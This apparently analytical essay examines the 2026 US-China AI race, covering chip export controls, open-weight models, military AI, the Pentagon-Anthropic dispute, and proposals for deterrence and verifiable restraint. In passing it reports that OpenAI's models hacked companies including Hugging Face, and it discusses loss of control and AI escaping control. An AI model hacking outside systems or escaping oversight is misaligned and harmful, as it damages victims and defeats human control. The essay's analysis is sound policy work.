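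Whatever their aims, the American and Chinese governments clearly respond to each other over chips. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips themselves in 2022 and 2023. China had been trying to build a chip industry for decades, but Chan argues that these measures pushed it to try to build almost the entire supply chain. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese companies made nearly 41 percent of the AI chips sold there.

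On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as seeing few orders. He says this is because China is building its own chips instead. If so, China is accepting slower progress now to become harder to cut off later, which makes sense for a country that expects a long contest.

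In open-weight models, the United States is responding to China. American companies have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In a report covered by The Record (November 2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees treat this as a security risk and call for more American open models. On 1 December, Amazon released an open model, Ergo, and pitched it as an alternative to the Chinese ones.

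Spending is weaker evidence of a race. China has a new $138 billion national venture fund, with robotics among its main targets. In the United States, most of the money is private. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune (October 2026). By Chan's figures, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years, a yearly rate roughly a fifth of Microsoft's in 2025. American companies seem to be responding mostly to one another, since they could spend far less and still stay ahead of China.

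The United States and China are therefore in at least one real race, over chips, and their companies are in another. Official talk about China affects the companies' race mainly by discouraging rules that might slow it. Edelman thinks officials in Washington use the word "race" partly to justify policies they already favoured, while in China the idea is more deeply built into politics and the economy.

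It is hard to know whether the United States or China would slow its AI development if the other did, because neither has done so. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that Washington fears China would catch up if it slowed down, while Beijing fears falling further behind.

### The leaders' talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and a fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. In Beijing in May, they discussed what Trump called "standard guardrails" for AI but signed nothing, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The Wire China reports that American media had expected them to cover unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

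*Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the US and Chinese governments reached two agreements on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September. They will set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The channel could be valuable in cases like the one in July, when OpenAI's models hacked companies including Hugging Face, which is based in New York. If the next victim is a Chinese power company, Beijing will need to find out quickly whether it is facing an accident or an attack.

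On the day the two governments announced these steps, Trump ruled out going much further. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to other supposed hoaxes. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not cooperating: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies do.

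In the 2013 model of AI developers, a team with a large and visible lead can take more precautions. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from America's lead. His argument is stronger against sharing technology than against cooperating on safety. As Zhang and Du point out, the United States could help contain AI-enabled cyberattacks without sharing its best models or slowing down.

China's published position is more cooperative. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says that China and the United States should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. He also says that AI must stay under human control, a point he repeated in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*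 (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Xi's statements don't show that China would accept a limit, because they commit it to very little. A country that is behind has more to gain from cooperation, and "not guard against each other" is also a polite way to object to chip controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. McGuire predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. A Chinese offer to let outsiders inspect its data centres would be much better evidence that it would accept a limit.

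Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel restricts how fast either country develops AI or how capable its models may become. This meets the second condition for an uncontrolled race, which is that no limit holds.

### How a contest between two could widen

Open-weight models are the quickest way for more parties to gain powerful AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models on sale by about three months. Epoch AI (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two estimates use different dates and tests, and both leave out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

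These gaps suggest how long only a few developers have a dangerous ability. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking. If the gap in cybersecurity stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities by about March or April 2027. Developers could prevent this by weakening their models' hacking skills before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This would work only if every developer near the frontier did it, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

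Copying also helps others to catch up. In "distillation", a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Chan considers this serious but doubts that it explains most of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish innovations of their own. Outright theft happens too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

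A developer that relies on copying may be a weaker rival than its position suggests. If the leader paused for three months, a follower three months behind that does its own research would catch up, but one that mostly trains on answers from the leader's models would soon run out of new material. Measurements of the gap can't distinguish these cases, because researchers took them while the leaders were still advancing.

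As AI development gets cheaper, parties with less money can reach the level that richer ones reached earlier. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with 7 percent of a leader's computing power could match the leader's present results in about two and a half years. The leader would also have improved by then, so falling costs do more to help followers reach dangerous abilities than to help them overtake the leader.

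The United States is also sending AI chips to friendly countries. In November 2025 it agreed to let state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. South Korea has a programme to develop national models, and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. These exports create new centres of computing power, but unlike downloaded models, they keep the buyers dependent on American permission for the next generation of chips.

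Europe has a different reason to compete. Edelman found European officials very anxious about relying on American AI that Washington could cut off, and they also worry about Chinese technology. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion. That is roughly a twentieth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in October.

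### Who could lead, and who could only follow

Computing power is far more concentrated than access to good models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Because this compares only two sites, China's overall disadvantage could be smaller or larger. Still, a shortage of chips limits who can train the most capable models, much as the need for enrichment plants limited who could build a nuclear weapon.

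The table sorts the main parties by what they could do at the end of 2026.

| Parties | Could they lead? | Main risks they add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and SpaceX's xAI close enough to try | Yes | Losing control of the most capable systems; pressure on each other to hurry |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | Only with many more chips, or a breakthrough in efficiency | Pressure on the leaders; powerful models that anyone can download |
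| Developers in Europe, the Gulf and South Korea | Not soon | More open-weight models; more places to steal models or chips from |
| Weaker states, criminals and terrorists using downloaded models | No | Cyberattacks and other misuse |

Trailing companies may not make the leaders go faster if each company responds only to its strongest rival. They matter more to a leader considering stopping. OpenAI's two-week pause in August used up about 15 percent of a three-month lead, which a company can probably tolerate, but a six-month pause would be twice as long as the lead.

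Open-weight releases could in theory calm a race by removing private leads, as complete and immediate publication does in Gan's model. But they come months after the leaders' own models, so the leaders still have an advantage to compete for.

All the companies that could lead are in the United States, and those closest behind are in China. The two governments could probably stop these companies together if they wanted to, though not every follower that already has chips and downloaded models. How long this remains true depends largely on chips. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, which gives Washington unusual power over everyone else's progress. But its export controls have encouraged China to build a separate supply. TechNode (December 2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's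 models. If China starts to export such chips in large numbers, Washington will lose much of its ability to slow other countries down, and any limit will need Beijing's help to work.

### Military AI and the pressure to hurry

Many more parties can compete in military AI, because a useful drone costs thousands of dollars rather than billions. The most controversial systems are autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. American policy allows them, subject to review by senior officials and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

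The war in Ukraine shows why armies want more autonomy. Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones, and both have responded with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables and with software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so an army would need about 13 or 14 drones for ten hits instead of 50 to 100. If only one side has this software, the other has a very strong reason to copy it. This competition is happening during a war, when restraint is least likely, but armies elsewhere are watching and buying.

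Armies also copy drones from both partners and rivals. Russia builds its own version of Iran's Shahed attack drone, and the United States reverse-engineered the Shahed to make a cheap drone called LUCAS, which it sent to the Middle East in December 2025. If any two of these countries reached an agreement, other countries would still have the design.

American officials have said openly that they are trying to match China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Two years later the programme had reportedly delivered hundreds. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a naval test off California one drone boat had stalled and another had crashed into it. The crash suggests that the deadline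 was based on a view about China rather than on the state of the technology. It doesn't show that the navy was cutting corners, since tests are meant to find such faults.

There is better evidence that the United States is willing to skip steps. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing by about half. His stated reasons were cost and bureaucracy, which would apply even without a rival. But his AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race that the fastest will win, and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. It also aims to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of public release, although testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

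AI can also produce decisions faster than people can check them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, people approved every strike but did little to check the system's choices.

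The American military said that it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. According to the Washington Post, planners used Maven, a targeting system that included Anthropic's Claude, to suggest and rank targets. The average doesn't measure how long people had to consider each target, because many teams work at once and planners had probably chosen a large share of the targets beforehand. The commander of American forces in the region said that humans always made the final decisions, but outsiders can't tell how carefully they made them.

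Two fast military AI systems facing each other would be more dangerous than either alone, because each could react to the other's mistakes before anyone intervened. Stock exchanges handle this problem with circuit breakers that halt trading, but no authority could halt two hostile armies in the same way.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the company argued that its models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and replied that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

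Anthropic refused to give way by a 27 February deadline. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label previously associated with foreign suppliers. The label could keep Claude out of military contractors' work as well as the Pentagon's. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

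Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. This resembles Tan's model, in which one party's restraint achieves little because another takes its place. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that its wording was as strict. The dispute suggests that one company's refusal can draw attention to a limit, but that a government with several suppliers can punish the company that insists on it.

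The break was not total, since Anthropic's chief executive still signed the White House accord in September.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Such an agreement would be the most important limit on military AI so far. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military pledge. The agreement may be an informal understanding, or Bessent may have read more into Xi's words than Xi intended. Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

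Even if both leaders meant it, the pledge would permit most of the conduct described above. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is still involved in the decision, and a single drone strike is unlikely to count as a "major" operation. The pledge would matter most for decisions to start a war, but no government is known to have wanted a machine to make those decisions.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. Many favour a two-part agreement that would ban weapons no human can control and regulate the rest. The talks work by consensus, so any major military power can block a result. The expert group leading the talks had a mandate to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In the UN General Assembly, where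 no country has a veto, more than 150 countries backed a resolution in late 2025 calling for progress. The United States and Russia voted against it.

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle, but only on a very narrow definition. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it defined unacceptable weapons as those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely restrict them.

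Voluntary rules have also lost support. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles. The United States and China did not sign. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves if their adversaries didn't do the same.

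Even with a treaty on autonomous weapons, compliance would be difficult to verify. The navies of the 1920s could count battleships, but counting drones would not show which ones attack on their own. The same drone can be flown by a pilot or choose its own targets depending on its software, which could be updated after an inspection.

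## Arguments for racing, and proposals to restrain a race

Many American politicians and technology executives think the United States should try to win the AI race instead of slowing it. Their argument is serious, and anyone who proposes limiting the race needs to answer it.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing say that a rival won't stop, that its victory would be worse than the dangers of racing, and that a safe lead would buy time for caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but set it out fairly, as four assumptions:

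1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing, or soon will be.

If all four are true, a country that stops alone gives its rival the advantage and leaves the world in roughly the same danger.

Supporters of racing can accept that AGI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States do extra safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. If the extra work took six months, the United States could do all of it and still finish first with a 12-month lead, but not with a one-month lead. The 2013 model of AI developers gives this some support, since a team with a large, visible lead can take more precautions without losing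 the race. Racing might also speed up safety research, because researchers need powerful systems to study and could use them as assistants. Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first to build very advanced AI is enough. It might let a country overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems, but not one that is only slightly behind. A large lead is also hard to keep, because spies can steal a model. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, while level 5 would withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

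Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, however, that China might be unable to compete even with stolen models, because it has fewer chips to run them on. A lead could also grow very quickly if AI began to improve itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are most likely to lose control of AI during rapid self-improvement, in which case no country would dominate. This is a good reason to fear such a race, but it doesn't show that a country that kept control would fail to dominate.

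The second assumption is therefore plausible but unproven. Doubts about it weaken the case for racing, because a winner who can't dominate gains less and poses less of a threat to the others.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Rendall and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, reply to Aschenbrenner that his plan works only if the leading government cares about safety when the time comes. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

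A lead gives a competitor room to be cautious but doesn't guarantee that it will be, and the record so far is mixed. Trump has used America's lead as a reason not to cooperate with China, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while its rivals kept working.

Building the lead also uses up time. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if nobody will stop when it is. Legislation, treaties and public debate also take time, and faster models do little to speed them up. Some safety research does need powerful models, as supporters of racing argue, but that is a reason to stay at each level of capability long enough to do the research, which a close race makes difficult.

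### Would racing invite an attack?

States have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would do so over AI. Their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since a large share of the world's advanced chips are made there.

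An attack looks unlikely while AGI remains uncertain. But if AGI will bring dominance, as some people believe, the losing side would have the strongest reason to attack just as the winner was about to succeed. A country falling behind might also automate its nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a set of payoffs to show how each reply changes the game. Only the order of the numbers matters.

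| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. Most of the argument is about the second and third rows, but a country has no reason to hold back in either. In the third row, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. The conclusion therefore depends on the last step, the claim that countries could gain a great deal from cooperating.

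The table may also overstate the payoff for racing alone. It lowers that payoff only to reflect doubts about dominance, but a country that races alone could also lose control of its AI. If the danger of such an accident lowered the payoff from 3 to 2, the third row would already be a stag hunt.

Neither version settles what to do about a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to answer that question because they think that no rival is certain to race and that a country can influence its rivals.

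### Does talk of a race help to create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even without a race, and could help start one. Such talk could have this effect in the stag hunt described earlier, where a country does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If American speeches lowered China's estimate from 55 to 45 percent, racing would become China's better choice, although neither country's aims had changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because China would race anyway.

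Two historical cases partly support this. Britain ordered extra battleships in 1909, and the United States sped up its missile programmes in 1961, partly because each overestimated what its rival was building. But those overestimates came mainly from intelligence reports rather than slogans.

The evidence on AI is weaker. Rendall and colleagues quote a later conclusion by Ó hÉigeartaigh that the story of China racing towards superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If the story drove China to race, China should have changed course as the story spread. Its clearest response has been to build its own chip industry, which American export controls explain better than American speeches. China had also announced in 2017, before the American talk reached its present level, that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

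The effect of talk of a race is easier to see inside the United States, where politicians cite the race as a reason not to regulate. Such talk has probably done more to stop the United States from slowing down than to make China speed up. But the two effects are connected, because the same talk helped to justify the export controls.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

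The threat has to work before anyone builds AGI. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate from its submarines, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a country that loses the race to AGI would have no second strike. Rivals must therefore detect the project in time, decide that it is dangerous, and act on incomplete evidence.

Delaney breaks the proposal into three steps, with the United States in the lead, and gives a probability for each:

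- China expects that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70 percent).
- China then carries out sabotage that delays the American project by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI development substantially. The probabilities are one analyst's judgments, but they illustrate how a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

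The most serious problem is the lack of a clear line to defend. A nuclear attack is a single event, but the United States could add computing power a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that deterrence can survive some vagueness. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down. Early, limited sabotage could also show where China's limits are.

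This answer works less well as defences improve. If AI helps companies fix security flaws, cyberattacks may stop working, leaving only missile strikes, which are much more likely to start a war. Developers could also move to underground sites or spread their training over many places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the threat of attack to delay dangerous AI for a while at best, because better algorithms will eventually let developers build it without huge data centres.

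A game devised by Root, a RAND analyst, gives another reason for caution. In its simplest version, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root's players therefore carry out sabotage, whereas the hope behind *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states will only need to threaten it. Adding decisive "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because in other models it lets rivals reward each other's restraint. A possible explanation is that a rival that has lost for good can't punish anyone in the next round.

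More parties would make mistakes more likely. If each rival had a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and sabotaging it without consulting anyone, each additional rival would make sabotage more likely.

| Parties in the race | Rivals watching each project | Chance that at least one sabotages it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 4 | 34% |
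| 10 | 9 | 61% |

If nine rivals acted together, and only when at least five of them were convinced, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.1 percent. If each was 80 percent likely to recognise a real bid, the group would still catch 98 percent of them. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies which voting rules make a coalition's threats most effective. But the nine might all rely on the same faulty intelligence, and a government that feared for its survival probably wouldn't wait for a vote. Each might also leave the sabotage, and the retaliation, to somebody else when the danger was real.

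Delaney notes that people who favour this kind of deterrence might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what they are doing. This could be reassuring between two parties, but if there were ten, it would also help the other eight steal the models.

Other analysts at RAND propose less threatening ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, instead of racing or trying to slow AI. A country can become more resilient without anyone else's consent, so this approach works with any number of rivals. It would do little about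 an AI system that escaped everyone's control.

### An agreement that others can check

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to help develop the tools for it. Critics replied that government limits could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

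The paper's two-firm model shows how an agreement could enforce itself. Each firm keeps its capabilities level with safety knowledge as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. The threat of a permanent race works if steady mutual restraint is worth more to each firm than a mutual race, provided the danger isn't so great that a firm would slow down even against a racing rival.

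In this model, restraint requires a firm that is ahead to let the other catch up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader slows down while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the leader ends up about 7 percent better off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes the race, having lost its lead and about 1.5 percent of the value. By these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

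With more rivals, the leader would need to be surer of each one. If one rival's racing would spoil the agreement just as badly, and each rival decided independently, the leader would need to be about 41 percent sure that each would keep the agreement in a race among three, 64 percent in a race among five and 82 percent in a race among ten. These figures rest on one set of assumptions about profits, and a government that feared domination would need much more trust. They still suggest that a leader can lose little by cautiously trying an agreement if it can see what its rivals are doing and speed up again.

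Inspectors could count advanced chips, visit large data centres and measure how much electricity these use. They would have more trouble telling what a computer was working on, and could easily miss a better algorithm, a stolen model or one trained on another model's answers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using hardware to assure states that a rival's AI work won't upset the balance of power. This could reduce the need for inspectors to see secrets, provided every country trusted the chips.

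Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on computing power. If developers keep halving the computing power they need every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 12,500 in two years and 1,600 in four. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. A treaty could lower its limit over time, but the lower limit would eventually affect ordinary businesses and universities. An agreement that relies on counting chips may therefore last years but probably not decades. That could still be long enough to make AI much safer.

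If the United States and China agreed to restrain the race, they could probably bind most other countries too, as long as few of those countries have enough chips to train the most capable models. They could sell chips and access to data centres only to buyers who accepted inspections, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear trade to safeguards. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but most of these projects would struggle to compete without a large supply of chips.

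They couldn't control models that people had already downloaded. The agreement would also need penalties, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for these apart from severe economic sanctions. An agreement among ten countries should be able to survive the loss of one, unlike the Washington naval treaty, which ended for everyone after Japan gave notice.

The larger obstacle is that the two superpowers haven't agreed to any limit. In June, the Hoover Institution historian Ferguson (2026) described two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Talks between the superpowers' leaders have since produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

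### Sharing safety research

Countries can share safety research without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that safety research could also make a race easier to stop. Suppose the danger is 0.4 once capabilities have passed the safe level, and the profits are the ones used earlier from the paper's model.

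| Speed of safety research, as a share of firms' top speed | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| 50% | Only racing |
| 75% | Either racing or restraint |
| 90% | Restraint, but not constant racing |

When safety research moves faster, firms give up less growth by waiting for it, so restraint becomes more attractive. Risk compensation doesn't undo the benefit here, because safety research raises the level of capability that firms can reach without any danger.

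Publishing a safety method takes about the same effort whether there are two rivals or ten, and all of them can use it. The weakness is that using it is voluntary, and a method that slows a developer down will appeal least to the one most determined to win. Some methods for controlling AI also make it more useful, which could speed up the race.

### Fewer projects

The most direct way to reduce the number of rivals is to merge their projects or to let only a few organisations have large amounts of computing power. Fewer teams usually meant less danger in the 2013 model. A single project would have no rivals, so it could stop for six months without being overtaken.

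A single project would also have nobody to restrain it. Whoever controlled the only superintelligence could use it against political opponents at home as well as enemies abroad. The project might also repeat a mistake that a competitor would have noticed. Supporters of an international project answer that several governments could run it together, so that no one government could misuse it. A rule that required, say, four of five governments to approve each major step would prevent one or two from taking over by vote. But the rule wouldn't stop the country that hosts the data centres from seizing them.

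The effect of a merger depends on who merges and how many rivals remain. If two of three rivals combined, the remaining two could end the race by agreement, so it would no longer be uncontrolled, but a merger of two among ten would leave nine, and the new project might frighten the others into working harder. Merging the American companies into one national project would end the race among them, but China could see it as an attempt at dominance. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended something similar, a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

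Limiting access to computing power would keep newcomers out of the race, but it would also protect the companies that already have the chips. Governments would have to trust those companies or supervise them closely. Countries without chips would have good reason to object and to look for another supplier.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority a monopoly on the most dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. A merger of AI projects would raise the same difficulty, because the leader would have to share its models before it could be sure that the others had ended their separate projects.
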